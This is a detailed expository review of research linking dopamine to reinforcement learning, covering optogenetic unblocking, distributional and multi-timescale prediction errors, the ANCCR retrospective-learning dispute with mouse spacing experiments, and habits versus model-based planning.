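The recordings showed that dopamine activity resembles a prediction error, but not that animals learn from it. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (2013), Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested whether they do, using a version of Kamin's blocking experiment.

Their rats first learned that they could get sugar water by entering a port during a certain sound. The researchers then added a light to the sound and kept the sugar water the same. An initial experiment without brain stimulation confirmed that the sound blocked learning about the light. In the main experiment, the researchers used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons fire in response to laser light. On trials with both the sound and the light, they activated dopamine neurons for one second as the sugar water arrived, when these neurons would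 not normally have responded.

When the light later came on alone, these rats spent more time at the port on the first test trial than rats in two control groups. One control group received the laser but lacked the gene that made the neurons respond to it, and the other received the laser between trials. Over all three test trials, the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), perhaps because sugar water no longer followed the light.

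Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the stimulation had simply made the sugar water more attractive. They stimulated the neurons while rats drank one of two equally liked flavours, and the rats' preference did not change. The stimulation therefore seems to have restored the error that the sound had removed, as Kamin's stronger shock did.

The researchers also replaced the sugar water with plain water, which should produce a negative error. Control rats soon lost interest in the sound, but rats that received stimulation along with the water largely kept responding. The next day, without any stimulation, these rats still went to the port faster than the controls but no longer stayed there for more time.

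Other experiments support a causal role for dopamine in learning. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, inhibiting dopamine neurons has the effect of a negative prediction error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) describes monkeys that saw one image followed by juice and another followed by juice plus dopamine stimulation. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, they preferred the second image, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020), experimenters altered dopamine activity in mice either when an image appeared or when the reward came, and learning depended only on the activity at the time of the reward.

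### Learning a spread of outcomes

Machine learning later suggested something new to look for in dopamine neurons. A standard TD learner stores one number for each state, the average of the total reward to come. If a character in a video game is about to jump a gap, it will either land or fall, and the average describes neither outcome. Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole spread of possible totals. A simple version keeps many predictions for each state, numbered *i*, and corrects each of them by its own pair of learning rates:

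V*ᵢ*(*s*) ← V*ᵢ*(*s*) + η*ᵢ*⁺δ*ᵢ* if δ*ᵢ* is positive

V*ᵢ*(*s*) ← V*ᵢ*(*s*) + η*ᵢ*⁻δ*ᵢ* if δ*ᵢ* is zero or negative

The error δ*ᵢ* is the usual *r* + γV(*s*′) − V*ᵢ*(*s*), except that V(*s*′) is now a random draw from the next state's predictions.

Suppose a cue brings either 2 or 6 drops of water, with equal chances. A prediction with equal learning rates for positive and negative errors settles at the average, 4. If the rate for positive errors, η⁺, is three times the rate for negative errors, η⁻, the prediction settles at 5. At that point, 6 drops give an error of +1 and 2 drops give an error of −3, so the weighted corrections cancel on average. With the rates reversed, the prediction settles at 3. If the cue always brings 4 drops, all three predictions settle at 4. The gaps between the predictions therefore reflect how variable the reward is. Researchers call the high predictions optimistic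 and the low ones pessimistic.

Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) explain in *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* that programs that predict the whole spread of possible rewards had already outscored standard ones on a set of 57 Atari video games. Researchers are still studying why, but one main reason seems to be that predicting the whole spread gives a neural network more information from which to build its internal picture of the game.

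If dopamine neurons work this way, the same reward should be better than expected for some and worse than expected for others. In the example, 4 drops would give the pessimistic prediction an error of +1 and the optimistic one an error of −1. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) looked for this in existing recordings from mice that had received seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 neurons, they estimated the reversal point, the amount at which the response changed from a decrease in firing to an increase.

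The reversal points ranged from a value between the two smallest rewards to one between the two largest. When the mice received 5 microlitres, 13 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. Measurement noise could not explain this variation, because reversal points estimated from one half of the data predicted those from the other half. Differences between animals could not explain it either, since the mouse with the most recorded neurons had both kinds of neuron.

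The theory also predicts that neurons which respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones have higher reversal points. Dabney and colleagues found this too. They used the reversal points and slopes together to reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards the mice had experienced. Earlier researchers had noticed that dopamine neurons differed in these slopes but had treated the differences as incidental or as measurement error.

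Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, looked in the striatum for the predictions themselves. Mice smelled odours that signalled no water, 4 microlitres, or an even chance of 2 or 6. They licked equally in anticipation of the fixed and variable rewards, but the pattern of activity across nearly 14,000 striatal neurons differed between the two. Two odours that both signalled the variable reward produced more similar patterns than one that signalled the variable reward and one that signalled the fixed reward. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted this code for variability but left the code for the average reward intact.

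The striatum has two main types of neuron, named D1 and D2 after their dopamine receptors. In these mice, D1 neurons mainly represented the upper end of the reward distribution and D2 neurons the lower end. This supports the theory fairly strongly. However, Lowet and colleagues note that other researchers have explained the original dopamine data differently, and some doubt that the brain represents a distribution of values.

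Why neurons differ is also unsettled. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* (2022) shows that the differences could arise if neurons rescale rewards with slightly different settings. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) argues that a code for the average alone would not produce such systematic differences. The test is harder to extend beyond dopamine neurons because many cortical neurons fire more for every reward cue, even the worst. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) therefore had to measure reversal points relative to each neuron's average response, so they do not mark the change from a negative error to a positive one.

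### Discounting at different rates

Dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount later rewards. In 2025, Alexandre Pouget, Naoshige Uchida, Paul Masset and colleagues published *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* in *Nature*. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Reward Center Tracks Not Just What, But When Rewards Arrive*, they recorded dopamine neurons in mice during two tasks and estimated a discount factor for each neuron. The discount factors varied widely, and neurons that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other, which suggests that the discount factor is a property of the cell.

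A learner with several discount factors can separate the size of a reward from its delay. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a state value of 0.81 could mean a reward of 0.9 on the second step or a reward of 1 on the third. With γ at 0.5, the value would be 0.45 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so a learner with both predictions can tell the cases apart.

This may also help explain why people and animals do not discount at a constant rate. If a brain averages a prediction that uses γ = 0.5 with one that uses γ = 0.9, the first step of delay reduces a reward's value by 30%. After ten steps, the γ = 0.5 prediction has almost vanished, and each further step reduces the remaining value by only about 10%. People likewise tend to be very impatient about short delays and much more patient about long ones.

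### A circuit that computes the TD error

To compute a TD error, the brain must compare its present prediction with the one it made a moment earlier. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the connection between the striatum and the dopamine neurons makes this comparison automatically.

In the first experiment, mice smelled an odour, and on 75% of trials a laser then activated dopamine fibres in one part of the nucleus accumbens in place of a reward. Over days of training, the odour began to cause dopamine release, and release dipped when the stimulation did not follow. Both effects were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. The D1 neurons in the same area also came to respond to the odour, and their response continued through the trial, as a prediction of reward should. The D2 neurons did not change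 in this way.

The researchers then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice without this training, using seven patterns of light pulses. If the neurons' activity represents value, the dopamine response should follow γV(*s*′) − V(*s*). Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped. During long, steady stimulation, it settled slightly below baseline. The equation predicts this too, because if value stays at 1 and γ is 0.9, the error is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If the circuit only detected change, dopamine would have returned to baseline.

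Campbell and colleagues used the size of these responses to estimate the discount factor, γ, at 0.53 per second. One earlier estimate from mice was 0.56, but another was about 0.9. The researchers suggest that the balance between excitation and inhibition in this pathway sets the discount factor, which could explain why it differs between neurons. Nobody has yet shown that changing this balance makes a mouse more patient.

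In a further experiment with natural reward, the researchers silenced this part of the nucleus accumbens with a drug. The dopamine neurons then responded much more to water that an odour had predicted, but no more than usual to unexpected water, apparently because the predicted water had become surprising again. The exact wiring is still unknown, but D1 neurons inhibit their targets, so they probably excite dopamine neurons indirectly, by inhibiting other cells that inhibit the dopamine neurons.

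### Where a single value error falls short

Dudhabhate and Costa point out that dopamine activity mostly fits the simple TD model in tasks that a simple TD learner could solve. The mismatches appear when animals do something more complicated.

Dopamine neurons can respond when an experimenter replaces an expected reward with a different one of similar value, even though the value prediction error should be zero. This response could explain why changing a reward's sensory properties undoes blocking, which the Rescorla–Wagner rule could not explain. Dopamine responses to a particular reward also shrink as soon as it loses its appeal to the animal, whereas a stored value would fall only gradually, as the animal experienced the reward again and found it disappointing.

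Animals also learn without reward. In sensory preconditioning, experimenters first present two neutral cues in sequence, such as a tone and then a light, and later pair the light with food. If the animal then looks for food when it hears the tone, it must have connected the tone with the light before either had any value. At that stage the reward and all the values were zero, so the TD error was zero too. Yet rats failed to connect the cues when experimenters suppressed their dopamine neurons during the change from the first cue to the second. When an earlier cue had blocked this kind of learning, stimulating the neurons restored it. Dudhabhate and Costa count such results among the strongest challenges to the standard theory.

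These findings also complicate the interpretation of the unblocking experiment. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020), experimenters stimulated dopamine neurons while rats learned about cues, with and without reward. The rats learned which events followed the cues, but the cues did not gain value of their own. The rats in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment may likewise have learned that sugar water followed the light, rather than that the light was good in itself, since either kind of learning would send them to the port.

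Dopamine ramps conflict with the prediction-error account in a different way. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the reward is 1, the correct values on the last four steps are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Each value is 0.9 times the next, so the prediction error is zero at every step and dopamine should not ramp under this account.

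The TD model can produce ramps if value rises more steeply near the goal. With values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the errors are 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32. An ordinary TD learner would correct these values until the errors disappeared, so this explanation must account for why learning doesn't remove them. The results from Campbell and colleagues fit the general idea, since dopamine rose slightly while they gradually increased the stimulation of D1 neurons. Other researchers think the ramps represent value itself, or motivation, and the dispute continues.

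The theory also never covered all dopamine neurons. In the 1997 recordings, each type of response was missing from at least a fifth of them. Dudhabhate and Costa write that signals resembling a reward prediction error are clearest in neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens. Some other dopamine neurons respond to movement or to the recent history of reward. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues likewise found that information about reward and behaviour is unevenly spread across groups of these cells (*Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, 2024). Signals that do resemble TD errors can still be biased. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* (2020) reports that in the dorsolateral striatum, the signal changed from negative to positive at unusually small rewards,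 as an error would if the predicted reward were too low.

In *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025) found a more surprising gap in the same region. They trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and 30 learned the task. Some of these mice paid attention to only one side. A mouse might turn one way when it saw the pattern on the left and the other way when it didn't. This worked as well as watching both sides, because the pattern never appeared on both at once. On some trials there was no pattern, and either turn had a 50% chance of being rewarded with water.

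In such a mouse, dopamine rose for a pattern on the left but not for one on the right, even when the mouse was equally accurate on both. A standard prediction error would have risen for both, since both led to water equally often. Liebana and colleagues reproduced the result with a neural network that has several teaching signals, each of which adjusts only some of the network's connections.

### Errors for separate features

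Several groups have tried to keep the TD equation while giving up the single value. In their models, different dopamine neurons carry errors for different kinds of reward or different features of the situation. Suppose an animal predicts food and water separately and combines the two according to its needs:

V(*s*) = *w*₁V₁(*s*) + *w*₂V₂(*s*)

Here V₁ is the predicted food, V₂ is the predicted water, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ represent hunger and thirst. If the predictions for a state are 3 units of food and 1 of water, a hungry animal with weights of 1 and 0 values the state at 3. Once the animal has eaten and is thirsty, the weights become 0 and 1, and the value drops to 1 without any new learning. This explains why dopamine responses to a reward can shrink immediately when the animal no longer wants it. It also solves the problem of the thirsty animal that approaches food.

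Explaining learning without reward requires a larger change to the theory. One proposal is that dopamine also signals errors in predictions about things other than value, such as which cue will come next. The first time a light follows a tone, the animal has not predicted the light, so there is an error even though no reward is involved. By correcting such errors, the animal learns a model of which events lead to which others. Other researchers propose that dopamine signals how noticeable or important an event is, or that it helps the animal work out what caused a reward.

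The proposal about predictions other than value seems the most promising of these, because it keeps the well-supported idea that dopamine signals errors and also accounts for sensory preconditioning. But it is harder to test, because a theory that allows errors about any feature can fit almost any dopamine response unless researchers specify in advance which neurons track which features.

### What the match means for building agents

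Finding distributional reinforcement learning in the brain is probably reason for only slightly more confidence that AI research is on the right track. Dabney and Kurth-Nelson write that the finding validates the algorithm and increases their confidence, but the Atari results were already direct evidence that the method helps a program, and would have been even if the mouse neurons had all been alike. The recordings do suggest that slow, noisy cells, each using a simple rule, could carry out the method. However, a brain may use a method because of limits that computers don't share. A program can store millions of experiences exactly and replay them, so it may not need the brain's solution.

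Dopamine activity that matches TD errors in a simple task is also consistent with several algorithms. When an animal only has to learn that a light predicts juice, a learner with one value prediction and a learner with many separate predictions can produce the same average signal, so the 1997 recordings could not distinguish between them. The match does not show that an agent needs TD errors either, since many developers now train language models without a critic (a learned value function).

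The match between dopamine activity and prediction error also does not show what an agent should be rewarded for. The model by Schultz and colleagues takes as input a reward that another part of the brain has already measured. Dopamine neurons could compute the error perfectly and still train an animal to seek something harmful, such as cocaine.

The mismatches may be more useful to designers, because they suggest changes that can be tested in a program, such as learning a separate prediction for each kind of reward. A delivery robot could learn to predict speed and damage separately instead of combining them into one reward. Its designer could then give damage more weight, and the robot's estimates would change immediately. But these estimates would still assume the old policy, so the robot would need more training to find the best route under the new weights.

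## Whether learning counts trials or time: the dispute over retrospective learning

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule and in temporal-difference (TD) learning, modellers usually set a fixed learning rate, regardless of the time between trials. A mouse that gets a tone followed by sugar water fifty times in an hour should therefore learn much more than one that gets it six times. Experiments published in February 2026 found that the two mice learn about the same amount. The researchers take this as support for a rival theory, in which animals learn by looking back from rewards and dopamine does not signal a prediction error.

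### Looking back from the reward

A TD learner predicts forward from the tone. An animal could instead wait until something important happens, such as a reward, and then search its memory for what came before. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn retrospectively like this. They argue that this takes less work, because an animal encounters many cues but few rewards. Their model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

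The animal stores P(cue | reward), the share of rewards that the cue preceded. To decide whether to lick when it hears a tone, it needs P(reward | cue), the chance that a reward will follow. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

Here P(reward) and P(cue) stand for how often rewards and cues occur overall.

Suppose a mouse hears ten tones that are each followed by sugar water, then ten that are followed by nothing. A TD learner with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the tone's value to 0.999 and then lowers it to 0.001. In ANCCR, only a reward can change the stored share of rewards that were preceded by a tone, so it is 1 after ten tones and still 1 after twenty. The ratio of rewards to tones falls from 1 to 0.5 and continues towards 0 as the older rewards fade from memory. The mouse stops licking but keeps the association. This would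 explain why animals relearn so quickly after extinction, which a single TD value cannot explain.

The two theories also differ on what dopamine signals. In TD theory, the dopamine response to the tone is γV(tone) − V(before the tone), the rise in expected reward. In ANCCR, the response measures how worthwhile it is to learn what causes the tone. The model first calculates how much more often the tone precedes reward than expected by chance. It then takes a weighted sum of this and how much more often reward follows the tone than expected by chance, and adjusts the result for other cues that already explain the reward.

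When one tone always precedes sugar water, both quantities grow as the mouse learns, so ordinary conditioning experiments cannot separate them. ANCCR also reproduced blocking and overexpectation in simulations. To test a case where the predictions differ, Jeong and colleagues gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random moments, about every 12 seconds, with no cue. In TD theory, the first drops are the most surprising, so the dopamine response should shrink slightly as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. In ANCCR, the response depends on the rate of past drops, which starts near zero, so it should grow. The response grew in every mouse, although the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

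In another test, Jeong and colleagues lengthened the delay between a tone and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice soon began licking later. If they discounted delayed rewards, their dopamine response to the tone should have shrunk, but it did not. When the tone stopped bringing reward altogether, the dopamine response continued after the mice had stopped licking.

### Ten times the gap, a tenth of the trials

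Students remember more from several short sessions than from one long one, and animals also learn more from each trial when trials are further apart. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. ANCCR turns it into an exact rule, because the stored share and the overall rates have to describe the same stretch of the past. It would be a mistake to combine a share from the last hour with rates from the last minute. The animal can update the rates continuously, but it can update the share only when a reward comes. If rewards are ten times rarer, each must therefore count about ten times as much. The learning rate per reward, α, is

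α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T/dt)

where T is the time between rewards and α₀ is the learning rate for the continuous updates, which happen every dt seconds. When α is small, it is roughly α₀T/dt, and so proportional to T.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested this on thirsty mice. Every trial consisted of a quarter-second tone, a one-second pause and a small drop of sugar water. Licking before the water arrived showed that a mouse had learned. Nineteen mice had an average of 60 seconds between trials and completed 50 trials in a daily session of about an hour. Another nineteen had 600 seconds between trials and completed six.

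The mice with 600-second gaps learned in 8.8 trials on average, and those with 60-second gaps took 94, excluding two mice that never learned. Other groups had gaps of 30, 300 and 3,600 seconds. In the table, the training time is the average number of trials multiplied by the average time between rewards.

| Gap between trials | Average trials to learn | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 100 minutes |
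| 60 seconds | 94 | 100 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 85 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 90 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 215 minutes |

When trials were 30 to 600 seconds apart, the total training time needed to learn did not differ significantly between groups, even when one group had a tenth as many trials as another. The rule failed at one-hour spacing, where it predicted learning in 1.3 trials but the five mice needed 3.6.

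Burke and colleagues measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens in some of the mice and found the same pattern. The tone began to raise dopamine after 3.6 trials with 600-second gaps and after 36 trials with 60-second gaps, which was 5 and 59 trials, respectively, before the mice began to lick. The final size of the dopamine response also grew with the gap, though not in proportion. The tone eventually produced 31% of the largest response to sugar water in the 60-second group, 47% in the 600-second group and 98% in the 3,600-second group.

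The rule also held for punishment. Fifteen mice heard a tone before each mild foot shock, and the shocks came about every 45 seconds for some mice and every 136 seconds for the others. The mice with three times as long between shocks needed a third as many trials to begin freezing at the tone and to develop a dopamine response to it.

In August 2026, the journal's *Publisher Correction* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) realigned misplaced plots for one mouse in the 3,600-second group without changing any results.

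### Time between rewards or time between tones

Mice with long gaps also had fewer rewards a day, so they may have been thirstier, and they had more nights of sleep for each trial. To test these explanations, Burke and colleagues gave 18 mice only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart. After 40 trials, these mice licked at the tone about as little as the original 60-second group had at that stage. Keeping another group in the apparatus for 55 minutes after the last trial made no significant difference, so extra time there without reward does not explain the result. The rate of sounds did not matter either, since mice with 600-second gaps still learned in nine trials when a different tone played about every minute during the gaps.

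If every tone brings a reward, the time between rewards equals the time between tones. The researchers separated the two by keeping the 60-second gap between tones and rewarding only half of them, which doubled the time between rewards. The mice should have needed 91 rewards to learn if the time between tones set the learning rate, or 44 if the time between rewards did. The mice that learned needed 45. They heard about as many tones before learning as mice that received a reward every time, so leaving out half of the rewards did not slow their learning.

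This result also counts against an older version of the spacing rule, in which learning speed depends on the gap between trials divided by the delay from cue to reward. Under that rule, the number of rewards needed for learning should not have changed.

When only a tenth of the tones brought a reward, dopamine began to respond to the tone after a median of five rewards, compared with four in the 600-second group. Licking followed the rule less closely, starting after a median of 16 rewards instead of eight. Even when half of the tones were rewarded, two of the ten mice never learned to lick at the tone, although their dopamine responded to it. The time between rewards seems to determine how fast the association forms, but other factors also affect whether a mouse acts on it.

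The type of reward matters too. Some mice received free drops of chocolate milk during the 600-second gaps. They should have needed about 27 trials to learn if they timed the gap since the last reward of any kind, and 8.5 if they timed only the gap since the last sugar water. They needed 12, so mice apparently time different rewards largely separately.

Another result from the half-rewarded mice is hard to explain with standard TD models. In these models, once a tone has value, omitting the water should produce a negative error, so the dip in dopamine should develop no later than the response to the tone. But the response to the tone appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, and the dip only after about 107.

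### Extra rewards with and without a cue

Some of the strongest evidence against ANCCR comes from an experiment on a different question. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) taught mice that odour A brought water 75% of the time and odour B never did. Other trials were blank, with no odour or water. They then added water to 75% of the blank trials. For one group this water came without warning, and for another a new odour, C, came before it. Water still followed odour A 75% of the time.

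Mice that received the extra water without warning licked less at odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell sharply. Mice that smelled odour C before the extra water kept licking at odour A, and their dopamine response fell much less.

Retrospective learning cannot easily explain this difference, because odour A now preceded half of all rewards in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of settings for ANCCR, and none reproduced the results.

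A TD model can explain these results if waiting between trials has its own value. Suppose odour A has a value of 0.7 and waiting has a value of 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the error when odour A appears is 0.6. Waiting becomes more valuable if water sometimes arrives without warning. If its value rises to 0.4, the error at odour A falls to 0.3, even though the odour predicts as much water as before. When odour C announces the extra water, an odour always separates the waiting period from the water. Discounting then keeps the value of waiting lower, so the error at odour A falls less.

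In a January 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, the ANCCR researchers Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues reply that mice generalise between cues. If some odour precedes every reward, they argue, the mice keep a general association between odours and water, which protects odour A. They point out that the mice in Qian and colleagues' experiment learned about odour C unusually fast. Their explanation is plausible, but it adds a new assumption to ANCCR.

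Their new experiments are better evidence. Mice learned that tones A and B were each followed by sugar water half the time. Tone A then stopped bringing reward. One group heard only tone A during this stage, while another also heard tone B, which still brought sugar water. Later, tone B stopped bringing reward too, and finally both tones were rewarded again. Mice in the first group started licking at tone A again within a few trials. Those in the second took as long as they had originally, and 40% never relearned. ANCCR predicts this, because every reward that followed tone B was one that tone A had not preceded.

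A third group heard tone A without reward for five days before starting sessions with tone B and sugar water. These mice also relearned tone A slowly, so the rewards had weakened its association even though the mice had stopped responding to it days earlier and never heard it in the reward sessions. A simple TD learner changes only the values of recent states, so it would not have changed the value of tone A. In a separate experiment, suppressing dopamine neurons when the reward arrived after tone B preserved the memory of tone A.

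### Why TD theory is hard to refute

The equation for the TD error does not specify what counts as a state, so the theorist has to decide what the animal notices, what it remembers and how well it keeps time. Different choices can lead to opposite predictions about the same experiment.

Qian and colleagues show this with four versions of their model. In the first, the time between trials has no states, so odour A should keep its full effect in both groups. In the second, each moment between trials has its own state, so the mouse can time the next reward perfectly and odour A should lose about the same amount of its effect in both groups. The third has a single state for the whole apparatus and gives roughly the right pattern, but only if mice discount later rewards more steeply than earlier studies found. The fourth worked best. It has two waiting states, one for early in the gap and one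 for late, and the mouse is unsure which it is in.

A defender of TD learning can nearly always respond to a failed prediction by changing the states the model uses. For example, Jeong and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine rose when a second tone sounded before the reward for the first had arrived. They had expected a TD model to treat the second tone as a sign that the first reward was not coming, and so to produce a negative error. If that were the only version of the model, the experiment would have seemed to refute TD learning. But a TD learner whose state includes every reward still due would produce a positive error, since one more reward is now on its way.

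Dopamine can rise steadily as an animal nears a reward, a pattern called a ramp. To explain why a predictable reward should keep producing errors, theorists have added sensory feedback, imprecise representations or lapses of memory to prediction-error models. ANCCR instead predicted when ramps would occur. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found ramps, as ANCCR had predicted, when the gaps between trials averaged 8 seconds but not when they averaged 55, and only if the tone's pitch changed as the reward approached.

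Choosing states after seeing the data is sometimes legitimate. The two-state version also explained why mice stopped licking after odour B and then gradually started again, which Qian and colleagues had not built it to fit. A stricter approach is to let a program find the states. Qian and colleagues did this by training small neural networks on the same sequence of odours and water, using only the TD error, and the networks reproduced the main results. When Jeong and colleagues applied this kind of network to their 2026 memory experiments, it failed to reproduce the difference in relearning, although another version of TD learning may yet succeed. ANCCR has some of the same flexibility, since it could account for the odour experiment only with generalisation between cues.

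The spacing results are therefore strong evidence against a fixed learning rate, but weaker evidence against prediction errors. Qian and colleagues did not test spacing, and they accept that TD models with fixed settings do not adapt to the timescale of events as ANCCR does. A variable learning rate could also work alongside a dopamine prediction error. In *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) studied rats in a task where the size of the available rewards changed without warning. The rats learned faster just after a change, but dopamine in the nucleus accumbens encoded the same prediction error whether they were learning quickly or slowly, so something other than this dopamine signal presumably set the learning rate.

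Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory in San Francisco developed ANCCR and led the spacing, ramp and memory experiments. Results from other laboratories would now help more than further adjustments to either model.

### What the rule would mean for a learning program

A program could follow the same rule by setting its learning rate to *k*T, where T is the time between rewards and *k* is a constant. In a training period of length D it would receive D/T rewards, so the total adjustment would be about *k*T × D/T = *k*D, which does not depend on T. A robot that learned in 90 minutes with frequent rewards would need fewer rewards if they were rare, but it would still take 90 minutes.

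Larger adjustments also make a learner more sensitive to chance. If rewards vary randomly around a fixed average and the learning rate is η, the variance of the learned value is η/(2 − η) times the variance of the rewards. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.1 increases that ratio from about 0.5% to about 5%. In the main spacing experiment, the tone always brought the same sugar water, so the mice had little randomness to average out.

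It is also unclear what should count as time. An hour of simulated time for a robot may take only a few seconds to compute. A language model that receives a reward for each answer has no natural equivalent of a ten-minute wait, and pausing the computer between answers would not make it learn more from the next one.

Burke and colleagues tried a version of the rule in a TD model. They set the learning rate to 1 − e^(−*k*T), with *k* at 0.0003 per second, which gives about 0.02 for the 60-second group and 0.17 for the 600-second group. This model fitted the mouse data much better than an ordinary TD model, but it still needed more total training time when the gaps were longer. The researchers call the change ad hoc because a TD learner updates at every moment and nothing in its design makes learning depend on the time between rewards. An engineer could still use the change if it worked.

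However, the simulated mice learned about only one tone and had no actions to choose. The paper reports no test of the rule in an artificial agent performing a task, so it does not show whether the rule would help such an agent. A fair test would compare the rule with the best fixed learning rate for each task, since designers already tune this number. A rule that matched the tuned rate would save the designer some trial and error, but it would have to beat that rate to make learning faster.

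The comparison should also include programs that store past experiences and replay them, because replay already lets a program learn more from each reward. Mice may do something similar during long gaps. Burke and colleagues doubt this, because the extra tones should have competed for replay but did not slow learning. They accept that replay favouring rewarded experiences would be close to retrospective learning. They also suspect that repetition still matters when a learner must tell similar things apart, such as tones of 440 and 444 hertz. Neural networks must learn many such distinctions, and a larger learning rate may not replace the examples they need. The idea that a rule like this would speed up machine learning is a conjecture until the rule beats well-tuned programs on real tasks.

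## Habits, planning and learned maps

Most of the learners described so far choose by comparing stored values learned from past rewards. This is called *model-free* learning because the learner keeps no record of where its actions lead. A *model-based* learner keeps such a record and uses it to work out the consequences of each option before choosing.

### Learning a maze without food

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published experiments in which hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Some rats found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer wrong turns. Others never found any and improved only a little. A third group found no food until the eleventh day. On the twelfth day these rats made about as few wrong turns as the rats that had found food from the start. They had apparently learned the layout before there was any food to find, which psychologists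 call latent learning.

A TD learner would behave differently because, without reward, every prediction error is zero, so ten days in the maze would leave all its values at zero. After finding food, it would need many runs for the food's value to spread back to the entrance. A learner that already knew the layout could calculate the best route as soon as it found the food.

The result is less conclusive than many textbooks suggest. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and counted as an error the claim that the experiments prove learning needs no reinforcement. The rats that never found food still improved slightly, and getting out of the maze may have been their reward. Tolman's evidence that rats take shortcuts is weaker still. In 1946 he and two colleagues blocked a path the rats knew and opened several new ones,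 and many rats chose the one that led towards the food. According to Kim's *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, several later studies failed to replicate this.

### Making the food unpleasant

The outcome-devaluation test is a cleaner way to find out whether an animal considers consequences. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter lets it eat the food and injects it with a drug that makes it ill, so that it comes to dislike the food. The rat then returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so that it can't learn from new presses that pressing brings food it dislikes.

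Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that Tolman's and Thorndike's theories make different predictions. Tolman's theory predicts that the rat will press less, because it has learned that pressing produces this food. Thorndike's law of effect predicts that the rat will press as much as before, because the food only strengthened the act of pressing.

Both predictions were right, under different conditions. In the early 1980s experimenters found that rats pressed less after moderate training but kept pressing after long training. Psychologists call the first behavior goal-directed and the second a habit. The two also depend on different parts of the brain. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, keep pressing for food they no longer want, whereas rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay goal-directed even after training that would normally produce a habit.

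A habit can persist in an animal that clearly dislikes the outcome. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an acquired aversion to sugar pellets pressed the lever as much as rats without the aversion when no pellets came, but less once pressing produced pellets again. Long training doesn't always lead to a habit. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, Delamater reports that rats trained on a sequence of actions for 60 days were as goal-directed on an overall measure as rats trained for 20.

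### The test on a small decision tree

Suppose that in the earlier maze, the box to the left of junction A holds sugar water, worth 2, instead of pellets. Turning right still leads through junction B to pellets worth 4, so with γ at 0.9, a fully trained Q-learner gives turning right at A a value of 3.6. Then, outside the maze, the experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the rat.

The Q-learner has no way to connect this with its turns, so it still goes right. It has to taste the pellets in the maze, and even then only the value at B changes at first. With a learning rate of 0.5, the values change like this:

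| Runs since devaluation | Right at A | Left at A | Right at B | Next turn at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 | 2 | 4 | Right |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2 | 2 | Right |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.5 | Left |

A model-based learner instead stores where each turn leads: turning right at A leads to B, turning right at B leads to pellets, and turning left at A leads to sugar water. It looks up the pellets' current value, finds that nothing beyond B is worth having, and turns left at A on the first run.

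The calculation is easy here because there are only three routes. With ten junctions in a row and two options at each, there would be 1,024. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a trade-off between stored values, which take little computation to use but are inflexible, and planning, which is flexible but takes a lot of computation.

### Which system should be in charge

An animal with both systems needs a way to decide between them when they disagree. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain follows whichever system's value estimates are less uncertain.

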